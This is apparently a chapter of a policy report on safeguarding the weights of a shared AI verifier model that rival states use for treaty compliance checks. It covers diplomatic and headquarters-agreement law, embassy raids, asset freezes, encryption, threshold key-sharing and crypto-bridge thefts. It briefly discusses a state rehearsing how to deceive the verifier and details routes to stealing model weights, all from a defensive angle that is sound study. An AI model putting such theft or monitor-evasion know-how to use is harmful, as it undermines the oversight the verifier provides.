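Under Article 22 of the *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations* (1961), the host's agents may not enter an embassy without the consent of the head of mission. They also may not search or seize property inside it, which would include servers. Article 24 makes the mission's archives and documents inviolable "at any time and wherever they may be". The embassy may communicate in code, and the host may not open or detain its diplomatic bag, so a courier could carry a drive across the border. Eileen Denza explains in her 2009 introductory note to the convention for the United Nations that even an emergency or an abuse of the premises doesn't give the host a right to enter.

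The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations protects one state's mission to another. It could cover a verifier that State B keeps in its embassy in State A's capital, but not one that a neutral agency holds. It also leaves the host some lawful ways to interfere. The host can expel any diplomat without giving a reason, so it could send home the only engineers who know how to run the model. It can keep the mission to a reasonable size, and the mission needs its consent to open an office in another town. The convention requires the host to provide "full facilities" for the mission's work but does not mention electricity, which the model needs to run.

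A neutral agency would need a headquarters agreement with its host, like the one the IAEA has with Austria. The *Agreement Between the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Republic of Austria* (1957), reproduced by the Centre for International Law, covers much of what a data centre needs. If power runs short, Austria must treat the IAEA's needs as equal to those of its own essential departments. The IAEA may operate technical facilities of any type. Austria may expel most IAEA staff only for abusing their right of residence. Export restrictions do not apply to articles the IAEA sends abroad for official purposes. A similar clause would protect a custodian from an export suspension like the one Switzerland imposed on Crypto AG's successors, though a lawyer might argue that weights sent over a network are not "articles".

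The agreement also has weak points. Austrian fire and sanitary rules still apply, and the Director General must arrange for utility workers to enter to repair pipes and cables when the utilities ask. But if Austria thinks its security requires special precautions, it must agree on them with the agency.

In June 2017, Estonia signed a treaty with Luxembourg to keep copies of its government data in a data centre there (*Agreement between the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg and the Republic of Estonia*, 2017). The preamble says that the Vienna Convention is "not sufficient" for hosting data and information systems. The treaty borrows heavily from the convention, but a memorandum attached to Luxembourg's bill says that the centre is not legally an embassy and that its staff have no personal immunity. A prosecutor could therefore question an engineer about what she knows, even though he couldn't enter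 the room where she works.

| | Embassy | IAEA in Vienna | Estonian data centre |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Premises | No entry without consent, even in an emergency | No entry without consent; fire rules apply | No entry without consent, which the host may presume in an emergency |
| Archives | Inviolable everywhere | Inviolable everywhere | Inviolable; all stored data count as archives |
| Servers | Immune from search and seizure on the premises | Immune wherever they are and whoever holds them | Estonia's equipment on the premises is immune from legal process |
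| Data in transit | Free communication in code; sealed bags | No interception or censorship; codes and sealed bags | Same treatment as an embassy; encryption allowed |
| Who can waive | Head of mission for entry; the sending state for diplomats' immunity | Director General for entry; the agency for legal process | Estonia's authorised representative for entry |
| Remedy | Expulsions, a break in relations, or a court that both states have accepted | Three arbitrators | Three arbitrators |

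A hostile host could exploit a gap in the Austrian arbitration clause. If the first two arbitrators can't agree on a third within six months, the President of the International Court of Justice can appoint one, but the text gives nobody the power to appoint the first two if one side refuses. Under the Luxembourg treaty, if any seat is still empty three months after a request for arbitration, either state can ask the court's president to fill it.

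A shared verifier would also need different rules on waiver. In each of these arrangements, one official's consent is enough to open the building. A and B could instead require the custodian to get written consent from both states before letting host officials in, with a narrow exception for fires. Even then, firefighters could enter only after the machines had shut down, so that a false alarm would not give anyone access to a running copy.

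### Whether weights are archives

No court seems to have ruled on whether a model's weights count as archives, and the Vienna Convention does not define the term. The IAEA's agreement gives an open list that includes manuscripts, films and sound recordings "belonging to or held by" the agency. A stored file of weights is much like a recording, and the words "held by" would help a custodian holding weights that belong to A and B.

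A host could answer that archives are records of an institution's business, while a model is a tool. Denza, in *Inviolability of the Archives*, describes Article 24 as essentially protecting confidential information. Weights are confidential, but they don't record anything the custodian has done. The host's argument would be stronger for a copy loaded into a chip's memory, which looks more like equipment in use than a stored document.

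Whether the weights count as archives under Article 24 of the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations hardly matters inside an embassy, because the rules on property protect the servers anyway. It could decide the case for an embassy's drive in a rented data centre, where protection would probably depend on Article 24 alone. The IAEA's immunity for property, by contrast, applies wherever the property is.

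Estonia "didn't want to be the first to go to court" to find out whether the convention applied, the lawyer Laura Kask explains in Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data*. Instead, the treaty declares everything Estonia stores at the site to be Estonian archives. Monaco opened a similar site in Luxembourg in July 2021, according to the Government of Luxembourg's *E-embassies in Luxembourg*.

A verifier treaty should do the same, and it should list the weights in storage and in memory, the keys, the prompt, the logs and the parties' records. It would also have to specify who owns these archives. Estonia's clause works because Estonia is the only owner. Shared weights would need either a treaty clause establishing joint ownership or an agency to hold them in its own name.

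### The raid on Mexico's embassy

Ecuador broke the embassy rule openly in 2024. The International Court of Justice's *Embassy of Mexico in Quito (Mexico v. Ecuador)* (2024) sets out what happened. Jorge Glas, a former vice-president with two convictions for corruption-related offences, had been inside the Mexican embassy since December 2023. In February Ecuador asked to enter and arrest him, and Mexico refused. On 5 April Mexico announced it was granting him asylum. Ecuador's foreign ministry called this unlawful but promised to keep protecting the embassy. At about 10 that night, armed officers entered, restrained the deputy head of mission and took Glas away.

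Ecuador's president had authorised the raid. Mexico broke off relations the next day and sued within the week. Mexico told the court that its empty buildings still held confidential documents, which Ecuadorian authorities might search. Ecuador promised to protect the premises, property and archives and to let Mexico clear them out. The court accepted those assurances instead of ordering emergency measures.

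Written arguments in the case will run until 25 February 2027, nearly three years after the raid, according to Vanguardia's *Se alarga pleito México-Ecuador* (2026). A verifier that had to wait that long would miss 11 quarterly checks. El Litoral's *México exigió a Ecuador admitir la "invasión" a su embajada en 2024* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Mexico's president was still demanding amends before she would restore relations.

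The rule was clear when Ecuador raided the Mexican embassy. Twelve days later, Ecuador's own National Court of Justice held that entering a mission always requires the consent of its head. The government wanted what was inside badly enough to accept the consequences. A similar seizure would be worse for a verifier, because a court can order a state to return a drive but can't ensure that the state hasn't kept a copy of the weights.

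Still, such raids are rare. Denza describes a high degree of observance and attributes much of it to reciprocity, because every state has diplomats abroad who are "in a sense hostages" for its good behaviour. After somebody inside Libya's mission in London shot a policewoman dead in 1984, Britain broke off relations but let everyone in the building leave. In the worst exception she describes, Iran's new government acquiesced in the detention of American embassy staff in Tehran for over a year. The United States won its case at the International Court of Justice, and Denza says the judgment helped it keep international support until Algeria brokered the staff's release.

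A neutral custodian is less able than a state to deter a raid by threatening to respond in kind. If Austria raided the IAEA, the agency would have no embassy of Austria's to threaten in return, because it has no territory. A and B would have to deter the host themselves, for example by agreeing in advance on penalties that both would impose if it broke in.

### What happens to ordinary property

In the following cases, no host had promised to treat the premises or data as inviolable under an agreement like Estonia's. The cases are therefore better evidence of what could happen to a verifier held by an ordinary company than to one under a headquarters agreement.

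SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative, carries payment messages between banks. In 2001 it stored the same data at one centre in the Netherlands and another in the United States. After the attacks of 11 September that year, the US Treasury used subpoenas to obtain records from the American centre, which the public learned only in June 2006, from newspapers. SWIFT later opened a centre in Switzerland and stopped sending messages between European banks to the American site. The United States then had to negotiate access with the European Union, which agreed in 2010. The second copy had made SWIFT's service more reliable but also put the data within reach of a second government. The SWIFT case is probably the closest of these to a theft of weights, because the copying left the originals in place and customers noticed nothing.

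Venezuela kept about 31 tonnes of gold at the Bank of England. In 2019 Britain recognised the opposition leader, Juan Guaidó, as interim president in place of Nicolás Maduro. Nobody disputed that Venezuela owned the gold, but two rival boards of its central bank claimed the right to give instructions about it. In December 2021 the UK Supreme Court held that British courts had to accept the government's recognition of Guaidó. The gold stayed in London even after the Venezuelan opposition dissolved his interim government.

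State B could lose its access to a verifier in the same way after a coup. Under the Estonian treaty, if nobody can identify Estonia's representative after the treaty ends, Luxembourg must protect the data as it protects its own archives and hand them over only to a legal representative. This protects the data but could keep them out of use for years. A verifier treaty could let scheduled checks continue while rival claimants dispute who represents the state, since those checks need no new instructions from either claimant.

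Russia's central bank has lost the use of far more. Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for investors, has €204 billion of Russian state assets, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russia's legal siege over assets continues* (2026). The EU froze them after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and agreed in December 2025 to keep them frozen indefinitely. The assets remain in Russia's name, but most of the interest they earn goes to support Ukraine. By the end of October 2026, Euroclear had made five payments totalling €8 billion.

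Russia has fought back in court. In May 2026 a Moscow court awarded its central bank about €200 billion in damages from Euroclear, and in October a higher court rejected Euroclear's appeal, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Eingefrorene Reserven*. Euroclear doesn't recognise the court's jurisdiction, and the European restrictions remain in force. The Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Russian Central Bank Challenges EU Regulation Blocking $230Bln Claim Against Euroclear* (2026) reports that the central bank has also challenged the EU regulation that blocks its claim. The Kyiv Independent puts Euroclear's direct costs from the sanctions and Russia's countermeasures at €233 million so far in 2026, including €162 million set aside for claims in Russian courts.

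A verifier's custodian could end up in the same position, with its host ordering it to refuse B and B's courts punishing it for obeying. B could pressure the custodian more easily if it had staff, bank accounts or a parent company there. As the interest payments show, a frozen asset can still be useful to somebody, and a host that froze a running verifier might keep asking it questions.

The Dutch government used a different method with Nexperia, a chipmaker in the Netherlands owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. In September 2025 it used a Cold War law on the supply of essential goods to gain the power to block Nexperia's decisions, because it feared that technology and production would move abroad. Within days, an Amsterdam court suspended the Chinese chief executive. China restricted exports from Nexperia's factory in China, carmakers began to run short of chips, and the Dutch minister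 suspended his order in November. The court left its own measures in place, and in February 2026 it ordered an investigation into how the company had been run.

A host could take control of the company that runs the verifier without removing any machines. The guards and engineers would keep their jobs but answer to new management, which could order them to export the weights. The parties would need a rule that the company loses its right to run the model as soon as control of the company changes. To enforce that rule, people outside the company would have to hold the decryption key.

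### One seizure with the machines off, and one with them running

Encryption can limit what a host state gains if it seizes the weights despite legal protection. Suppose a custodian in a neutral country, State N, holds the trillion-weight verifier that A and B use for their quarterly checks, and N's government sends armed officers to seize it.

If the machines are off, the officers find drives containing a terabyte of encrypted weights, and the key is in another country. A computer testing a trillion trillion keys a second would need more than 10^45 years to try them all. N has denied A and B access to this copy but has not obtained usable weights. The parties switch to a backup that is stored at another site and encrypted with a different key. They then destroy every copy of the first key, because N can keep the encrypted file for decades and wait for the key to leak.

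This works only if nobody in N can produce the key. N could jail an engineer who knew the key until she gave it up, or order one who didn't to request it from abroad without revealing the seizure. The people who hold the key, or shares of it, should therefore release it only after checking that the custodian still controls the site.

Now suppose the officers arrive on the second day of a checking session. The custodian has already used the key, and readable weights are in the memory of 13 chips. If the staff cut the power in time, the memory loses its contents and N gets only encrypted drives, as before. If the officers keep the machines running, they may be able to copy the weights, unless special hardware prevents it. Copying them over a fast network inside the building could take less than two minutes. N would also get any readable logs A and B had submitted for that session.

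If the custodian loads the model on only eight days a year, officers who arrive on a random day have about a 2% chance of finding a running copy. N could improve its odds by watching the site's power supply, because 13 chips under full load can draw around 9 kilowatts. The custodian could hide the pattern by running meaningless calculations on the other days.

A better safeguard is to have the machines wipe their memory whenever someone forces a door or the connection abroad fails for more than a minute. N could then end any session by cutting a cable, but it would be much less likely to get the weights. A verifier with a good backup can recover from a lost session, so the parties should accept wipes triggered by false alarms. After a raid they should scrap any machines they get back, since N may have altered the hardware.

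### Two flags or a third state

The parties could also choose a site that the host has less reason to attack. For example, B could keep a copy in A's territory under B's diplomatic protection, and A could keep one in B's territory on the same terms. Each state would then have something to lose by raiding the other's site, the same reciprocity that protects embassies.

That deterrent may fail badly in a crisis. Suppose each state has a 5% chance in any year of seizing the copy on its soil. If the seizures were independent, the chance of losing both copies in the same year would be only 0.25%. But if a first seizure provokes a matching one half the time, that chance rises to about 5%. A third copy outside both countries would be much less likely to be lost in the same dispute.

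A third state has no copy of its own at risk abroad, and either rival may be able to pressure it. It may also belong to a bloc that takes sides, as Belgium does. But it has no verdict about itself to avoid and less to gain than a rival from rehearsing against the model, so it is the safer host for a running copy. Encrypted copies are better suited to the rivals' own territory, because a raid there would yield no usable weights as long as the key was safe.

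Moving the machines to a third state doesn't necessarily remove them from a rival's legal reach. Under the CLOUD Act, a US law from 2018, American authorities can order companies under US jurisdiction to hand over data they control abroad. A data centre in a neutral state with an American operator would therefore be subject to both governments' legal demands, even if the parties to the treaty intended otherwise.

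The host agreement should also let a reluctant host end it lawfully. Luxembourg can end its treaty with Estonia on 24 months' notice, but Austria's agreement with the IAEA ends only by mutual consent or when the agency moves its headquarters out of the country. A fixed notice period seems better for a verifier. A government that no longer wanted the site could give notice instead of raiding it or cutting off the power. With 24 months' notice, the parties would have time for eight more quarterly checks while they prepared another site.

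## Splitting the decryption key among several holders

A host state that seizes encrypted weights cannot use them without the key. If a single official holds the key, the host only has to bribe or threaten that official, and if the official loses it, nobody can decrypt the weights. The parties can reduce both risks by dividing the key among several holders, so that an agreed number of them must cooperate to decrypt the weights.

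### Why the key and not the weights

The key is easier to split than the weights. If the parties divided the weights, a holder with half the file could read half the model. Some methods prevent a single holder from reading anything, but they make each share as large as the original. For a one-terabyte model, three holders would have to guard three terabytes in total and combine at least two shares for every check. Three shares of a 32-byte key total about 96 bytes, and the encrypted weights can be stored in several countries.

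Cutting the key into chunks would be a mistake. If four holders had eight bytes each, any three could pool theirs and guess the last eight. A computer testing a trillion guesses a second would find them within about seven months.

### Shamir's scheme in small numbers

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a better method in 1979. It uses the fact that two points determine a straight line, while many lines pass through any single point.

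Suppose the key is 7. The dealer, the person or machine that creates the shares, picks a random slope, here 3, which gives the line f(x) = 7 + 3x. All the arithmetic is modulo 11, which means the dealer divides each result by 11 and keeps the remainder, a whole number from 0 to 10.

| Holder | Calculation | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7 + 3 × 1 = 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 7 + 3 × 2 = 13, which leaves 2 | 2 |
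| 3 | 7 + 3 × 3 = 16, which leaves 5 | 5 |

The dealer then destroys the key and the slope. Holders 1 and 2 can together recover both. The line goes from 10 at x = 1 to 2 at x = 2, a change of −8, or 3 modulo 11. The slope is therefore 3, and stepping back from x = 1 to x = 0 gives the key, 10 − 3 = 7.

From its own share, Holder 1 knows only that the line passes through 10 at x = 1. The slope would be 10 if the key were 0, and 6 if the key were 4. Each of the 11 possible keys fits exactly one slope. The dealer chose the slope at random, so the share makes no key more likely than any other, however much computing power the holder has.

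For a real key, the dealer replaces 11 with a prime number of about 78 digits, and each share is then about as long as the key. To require three holders, the dealer uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine. In general, a k-of-n threshold uses a polynomial whose highest power of x is k − 1.

### Catching a false share and replacing a stolen one

A dishonest dealer could give one holder a useless number, and nobody would notice until an emergency. In 1987, Paul Feldman published a remedy called verifiable secret sharing. In the example, the dealer publishes 2^7 and 2^3 modulo 23, which are 13 and 8. (Powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps modulo 23, which matches the shares' arithmetic modulo 11.) Holder 2, whose share is 2, calculates 2^2 = 4 and checks it against 13 × 8^2 modulo 23. That is also 4, so her share lies on the dealer's line. If she had received a false share of 6, she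 would have calculated 2^6 modulo 23, which is 18 and doesn't match. With numbers of realistic size, no known method lets an ordinary computer work back from the published values to the key in practical time.

This check proves that the shares belong to one key, but that key might still not open the weights. The parties should therefore rebuild the key from the shares once, decrypt the file and compare the hash. The best time to do this is when they first encrypt the weights, because a readable copy is in the room anyway.

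Holders can also replace their shares without changing the key, a method that Amir Herzberg, Moti Yung and two colleagues described in 1995. They add a random line that passes through zero, such as 4x, whose values at the three points are 4, 8 and 1. The shares 10, 2 and 5 become 3, 10 and 6, and any two of the new shares still give 7. A thief who stole holder 1's old share and later holder 2's new one would have 10 and 10, which give the wrong key. Each holder should pick such a line and the holders should add them all, so that no single holder knows the total and can use it to convert old shares into new ones.

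Refreshing works only if the holders erase their old shares. Any two who secretly kept theirs could still rebuild the key.

### Choosing the threshold

Suppose each of three holders has a 5% chance per year of a thief obtaining its share and a separate 5% chance of losing it. Under a 2-of-3 scheme, the chance that a thief gets at least two shares in a year is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7%. The chance that at least two holders lose their shares, which would lock everyone out, is also about 0.7%.

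| Rule | Shares a thief needs | Losses that lock everyone out | Chance of theft | Chance of lockout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1-of-3 | 1 | 3 | 14% | 0.01% |
| 2-of-3 | 2 | 2 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 3-of-3 | 3 | 1 | 0.01% | 14% |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 3 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 5-of-7 | 5 | 3 | 0.0006% | 0.4% |

With three holders, the parties can reduce one danger only by increasing the other. Adding holders reduces both, provided the new ones are as careful as the existing ones. But it would require more vetting and travel, and it would be hard to find seven holders whom both rivals accept.

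Refreshing the shares regularly also reduces the risk of theft. Without it, each holder has a 40% chance of leaking its share over ten years, and a thief who needs two of the three shares has a 35% chance of getting them. If the holders refresh their shares every year, the thief must get two in the same year, and the ten-year chance falls to 7%. The 7% figure assumes that a spy who steals one share doesn't stay in place to steal the next. All the figures assume that the holders fail independently, which may not be true of governments under the same pressure.

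### Consent and denial

Holders can also refuse to cooperate. Suppose States A and B hold two shares each and a neutral body, N, holds one.

| Shares needed | Who can rebuild the key | Who can block it alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | A alone, or B alone | Nobody |
| 3 | Any two of A, B and N | Nobody |
| 4 | A and B together | A or B |
| 5 | A, B and N together | A, B or N |

With a threshold of 3, A and N can decrypt the weights without B's consent. With a threshold of 4, both rivals must consent, so either can stop an inspection.

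Every other allocation involves the same choice. If the holders other than B have enough shares between them to reach the threshold, they can decrypt without B; otherwise, B can block them. The same is true of A.

For a verifier, 3 is probably better, because a suspected state would have an obvious use for a veto. A would then need only N's one share to steal the weights, so N should not keep that share in one place. N could split it among five neutral states under a 3-of-5 rule. If A had a 5% chance of compromising any one of them, its chance of getting N's share would fall from 5% to about 0.1%. B would still have to rely on the neutral states' honesty rather than on a veto of its own.

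The parties could keep a veto for updates, where it does less damage because the old model would keep working. Shamir's scheme can also split a digital signing key, so the parties could require three shares to decrypt the current weights and four to sign a new version. Either rival could then block an update. This helps only if the machines that run the verifier reject unsigned weights.

Splitting the decryption key under two different rules would achieve nothing. If one copy of the weights took three shares to open and another took four, a thief would target the first, since both copies contain the same weights.

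### The key to the internet's root zone

The internet has relied on a key under shared control since 2010. The domain name system turns names into the numerical addresses that computers use, and the root zone is the list at its top. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates the system, keeps a key whose signatures let computers detect forged entries, which could otherwise direct people to false websites. According to ICANN's *Inside the Room*, its staff and independent experts meet to use the key about four times a year.

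They do so at two sites, both in the United States. *Root KSK Ceremony 61* (2026), a record from IANA, the ICANN service that manages the root zone, covers a meeting in Culpeper, Virginia, on 30 April. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) covers the next meeting, in El Segundo, California, on 12 August, and provides the script, the machines' logs, film from three cameras, and the signing computer's operating system with its hash.

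IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) keeps the root zone key inside a sealed device and requires three of seven outside experts, called crypto officers, to be present for as long as the device is active. Each officer holds the physical key to a safe-deposit box containing credentials for the device. The policy sets every smart card's PIN to 11223344 and publishes it, so security depends on who can reach the cards.

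Seven other experts hold shares of a different key, which encrypts the backups. Five of the seven must cooperate to rebuild it, and no person or organisation may hold the whole key. This is much closer to what a verifier needs. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists two holders from the United States and one each from China, New Zealand, the Czech Republic, Denmark, and Trinidad and Tobago. Neither the two Americans nor the Chinese member could rebuild the key or stop the others from rebuilding it. But these holders serve as independent experts, whereas a government that sent an official to hold its share would expect to give him orders.

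These share holders have to prove every year that they still have their cards, and every five years they travel to a site to test or replace the cards. In an emergency, they may have to reach a site within about 48 to 72 hours of its announcement, according to IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles*. If anyone loses track of a card or backup device while distributing a new key, IANA treats that key as compromised and never puts it into service. A verifier treaty could adopt all of these rules.

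The locations would be harder for rivals to accept. The officers must keep valid travel documents, including a US visa if they need one, and only one of the 14 officers at the two sites is listed as American. The United States could stop a ceremony by refusing entry to the others. The policy requires an emergency procedure for when too few representatives can attend. Rival states would want to examine that procedure closely, since it might also be used to bypass holders who refuse to take part.

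A late ceremony also does less harm to the internet than it would to a treaty. The August meeting produced signatures for the quarter that began seven weeks later, so there was time to try again. A treaty's verifier can't produce its verdicts in advance, because the logs it has to check don't exist yet.

Another difference is that the root key can be revoked. According to IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*, ICANN switched to a new root key on 11 October 2026 and plans to revoke the old one in January 2027. Computers that follow the standard will then stop trusting the old key, so it will be of little use to a thief. A decryption key can't be revoked in this way, because it will still open any old encrypted copy of the weights.

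### The election nobody could count

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the professional body for cryptographers, held an online vote in 2025 for three directors and four officers. IACR (2025) scheduled voting from 13 October to 14 November and named a three-member election committee. Each member served as a trustee with a separate private key, and counting the votes required all three keys, so no two trustees could collude to read individual votes.

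One trustee then lost his key for good. The other two had already done their part, but nobody could finish the count without his key. On 21 November IACR cancelled the result and opened a new vote, to run until 20 December. It called the loss "an honest but unfortunate human mistake". Schneier (2025), in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, identifies the trustee as Moti Yung, one of the cryptographers who described share refreshing in 1995. Yung's expertise did not prevent the loss, and an official in a foreign ministry could make the same mistake.

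The association switched to a 2-of-3 threshold and promised written instructions for trustees. Readers of Schneier's blog pointed out that this allows two trustees to collude, which the original rule was meant to prevent. One suggested a 3-of-5 threshold, which would stop any two trustees from colluding and still work if two keys were lost.

The IACR lost only about five weeks, because its members could vote again. Parties who lost the key to their only copy of a verifier would have to train another, and all their tests of the first would be wasted. That is another reason to encrypt the backup with a different key.

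### What happens once the key is whole

Splitting the decryption key protects a stored copy of the weights well, but the protection largely ends when somebody uses the key. ICANN uses its root key inside a sealed device that receives a short record and returns a signature. Using a verifier's key, by contrast, must release a terabyte of readable weights into the memory of 13 chips.

Suppose the holders arrive for a quarterly check and enter three shares into the custodian's computer, which rebuilds the key, decrypts the file and loads the model. The computer's administrator can then copy the weights, as on any ordinary machine, and can save the key too. Requiring four or five shares instead of three would not prevent this.

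The holders can decrypt the weights without rebuilding the key. In the IACR's voting system, each trustee uses his own key to do part of the decryption, and the system combines the results. That works for an election because the combined output is a tally that everyone wants to publish. For a verifier, the combined output would be either the readable weights or a key that opens them, so whoever controlled the machine that combined the results could still copy the model.

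Even a small risk per session adds up. If each session carries a 1% chance that someone copies the key or the weights, and the parties hold eight a year, the chance of at least one theft in ten years is 55%. Judging both states' logs in the same session would halve the number of sessions and cut the chance to 33%. The parties could also encrypt the weights under a new key each time and destroy the old copies. That would stop a thief who had taken only the key, but not one who had also kept a copy of the old encrypted file.

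To close the gap, either the machine must hide the decrypted weights from its operator, or the parties must run the verifier without ever assembling the weights in one place.

### Locking the model to approved chips

Model locking is a proposal for the first of these. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes it as part of a plan for halting dangerous AI development. A secure processor would sit between each AI chip and everything connected to it, and encrypt any weights that left the chip. Researchers could train and test a model as usual. To run it anywhere else, they would need a decryption key from an oversight body, such as a national regulator or a treaty organisation, and only approved chips could use that key.

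The paper mentions requiring several parties to authorise the release jointly, but only as a possible extension. For a verifier, this would be the main benefit. Shamir's scheme could divide the release key among A, B and neutral holders, and the key would decrypt the weights only inside the approved chips. An administrator could then run the model without being able to copy it. The weights could be encrypted this way from the first day of training, so that even the developer never had a readable file.

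Nobody can buy such chips yet. Al Ramiah and colleagues rate the lock as difficult to build because manufacturers would have to adapt the chips, and they cite Scher and Thiergart's estimate that the research would take one to five years. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) still lists both shared control of models and the prevention of model theft as unsolved. The parties would also have to trust the chips' maker, who could leave a way around the lock.

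Model locking also does not stop the original developer from misusing a model on its own chips, as Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge. State A's developer could therefore practise deceiving the verifier without copying it. To prevent that, the parties would have to control access to the training chips as well as the release key, and cap the number of test queries from the day training began.

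## When key holders are not independent

The low theft figures for a split key assume that the holders fail independently. Under a 2-of-3 rule in which each share has a 5% chance per year of being stolen, the chance that a thief gets at least two in a year is about 0.7%. But if one organisation holds two of the three shares, a thief only has to break into that organisation, and the chance is 5%, about seven times as high. The organisation could also lock everyone out by losing its two shares or refusing to use them.

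The best evidence of how this happens comes from digital currency companies, which often require several key holders to approve a payment. Thieves have repeatedly attacked these groups of key holders, and some companies have published detailed accounts of the attacks.

### Nine keys and an old permission

In March 2022, thieves took about $620 million from a bridge, a service that moves digital currency between blockchains (shared public ledgers). The bridge connected Ethereum to Ronin, a smaller blockchain built for the online game Axie Infinity. Nine computers called validators each had a private signing key, and a withdrawal needed signatures from five of them.

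Ronin's *Back to Building* is the post-mortem from Sky Mavis, the company behind the game Axie Infinity. Sky Mavis ran four of the validators, and Axie DAO, a separate organisation connected with the game, ran another. In November 2021 Sky Mavis was struggling with a surge of users, so Axie DAO gave the company permission to sign some transactions on the DAO's behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission. Anyone who got into Sky Mavis's systems could therefore obtain Axie DAO's signature as well as Sky Mavis's four, making five in total.

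On 23 March the thieves withdrew 173,600 ether (Ethereum's currency) and 25.5 million USDC (a digital token worth about a dollar) in two transactions. Sky Mavis had no proper system for tracking large withdrawals and discovered the theft six days later, after a user reported being unable to withdraw 5,000 ether. UPI (2022) reported that the FBI blamed the Lazarus Group and APT38, hackers connected to the North Korean government. The U.S. Treasury called it the largest theft of virtual currency up to then.

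If each organisation had a 5% chance per year of a break-in, and the validators outside Sky Mavis all had different owners, the risk would depend heavily on who controlled the keys, even though the five-of-nine rule stayed the same.

| Who controls the nine keys | Chance of theft in a year |
| --- | --- |
| Nine separate organisations | 0.003% |
| Sky Mavis has four, and five others have one each | 1.1% |
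| The same, but Sky Mavis can also sign for Axie DAO | 5% |

Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) explains that Sky Mavis had set the threshold at five because some validators lagged behind the blockchain. After the theft, it raised the threshold to eight and replaced its own four validators. It planned to expand to 21 validators within three months and eventually to more than 100, and to require a person to be involved in very large withdrawals. A threshold of eight would have left these thieves three signatures short. But it also let Sky Mavis block every withdrawal by itself, because no more than one validator could be missing.

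Adding validators helps only if other organisations control them, so Sky Mavis was only partly right to name the small number of validators as the root cause. If it ran 10 of 21 validators and the threshold were 11, an attacker who broke into the company would again need only one forgotten permission to reach the threshold.

Each Ronin validator had a complete key of its own, and the bridge checked whether the number of valid signatures met a threshold. A verifier's holders would instead have pieces of one decryption key. The lesson still applies, because under either method anyone who controls enough holders has the power of the whole group. A verifier's holders could also delegate. For example, a neutral state that couldn't send its official to a session might let another state's official use its share, so the treaty should make any such permission expire when the session ends.

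A theft of weights would be harder to notice than the theft of ether, because copying leaves the originals in place, whereas a customer eventually ran into the shortfall in ether. It would also be harder to put right, because money can't retrieve a copied model. Sky Mavis could at least promise to repay its users, with help from $150 million raised from investors.

### Low thresholds, a false screen and false records

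In June 2022, thieves took $100 million from Horizon, a bridge owned by the company Harmony. The bridge had five validators but needed approval from only two, according to Halborn's *Explained*. The Record's *FBI* reports that the FBI later blamed Lazarus for this theft too. A threshold this low is risky even when the key holders are independent. If each key had a 5% chance of theft, thieves would have a 2.3% chance of getting enough keys under a 2-of-5 rule, compared with 0.1% under a 3-of-5 rule.

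Drift, a trading platform, lost about $280 million on 1 April 2026, according to Bloomberg's *A $280 Million Crypto Hack Exposes a Human Weak Link in DeFi* (2026). The security firm BlockSec concluded that the attacker had misled two of the five people on Drift's security council into signing harmful instructions, and used the signatures later. BlockSec reached this conclusion before Drift had published a full account, so it may need correcting. A treaty could guard against this kind of attack by making each approval valid for only one named session.

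In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a digital-currency exchange, without stealing its signers' keys. The FBI (2025) attributed the theft to North Korea. The transfer needed at least three signers. All of them were Bybit employees who approved transfers through the same outside platform, according to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) explains that the thieves changed what the platform displayed, so the signers approved a different transaction from the one they saw. The signers did not check the full details on their own signing devices, according to an analyst cited in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*. Two more employees who looked at the same screen and skipped the same check would probably have approved the transaction too.

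The holders of a verifier's key shares could all follow the rules and still give away the key. This could happen if they all used the same program, and it showed the agreed machine as the destination while sending their shares to a thief's machine.

The best-documented case of 2026 involved false records. On 18 April, thieves took about $292 million from a bridge belonging to KelpDAO, a digital-finance project. Before the bridge released tokens on one blockchain, it needed confirmation of a matching event on another. It relied on a single service for this, run by LayerZero Labs. The service used several signers, but LayerZero Labs held all their keys.

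According to LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Report* (2026), attackers took over two servers that supplied the signers with data about events on another blockchain. The servers were in different regions, but the attackers reached both through one developer's access. They also overloaded an outside source of the same data, so the system fell back on the two compromised servers. The signers then produced valid signatures for an event that had never happened. LayerZero's monitoring tools did not detect the attack because the servers sent them correct data.

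Because of the fallback, an outage led to a theft. A verifier treaty would have the same weakness if it required fewer shares whenever some holders were out of contact, because an attacker could cut their communications to lower the threshold. An emergency rule should postpone the session or move it to another site, but keep the threshold unchanged.

The two companies dispute who was responsible for the weak setup. Two days after the theft, KelpDAO said that the single-service setup was LayerZero's default, according to The Block's *Kelp DAO shifts blame to LayerZero for $292 million exploit* (2026). About 47% of LayerZero's applications used a similar setup at the time, according to data from Dune cited by ForkLog. In an apology on 8 May, LayerZero (2026) said it had been a mistake to let its service act alone for high-value transactions. In its incident report, published ten days later,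 LayerZero said that KelpDAO had switched from two confirmation services to one. Whichever account is right, the parties to a verifier should make the threshold as hard to change as the weights.

These cases can't show how often shared approval fails, because successful defences get little publicity. The key holders were companies, not governments, and investigators or the victims linked every theft to North Korea, so the evidence mostly reflects one state's methods. Still, a great power trying to steal a verifier would probably be at least as skilled and patient.

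### Why adding holders may not help

Suppose all the holders keep their shares on the same type of device, and each year there is a 1% chance that a hidden fault exposes every share at once. This is in addition to the 5% risk that each holder faces separately.

| Rule | Chance of theft, independent holders | Chance of theft, with the shared fault |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2-of-3 | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
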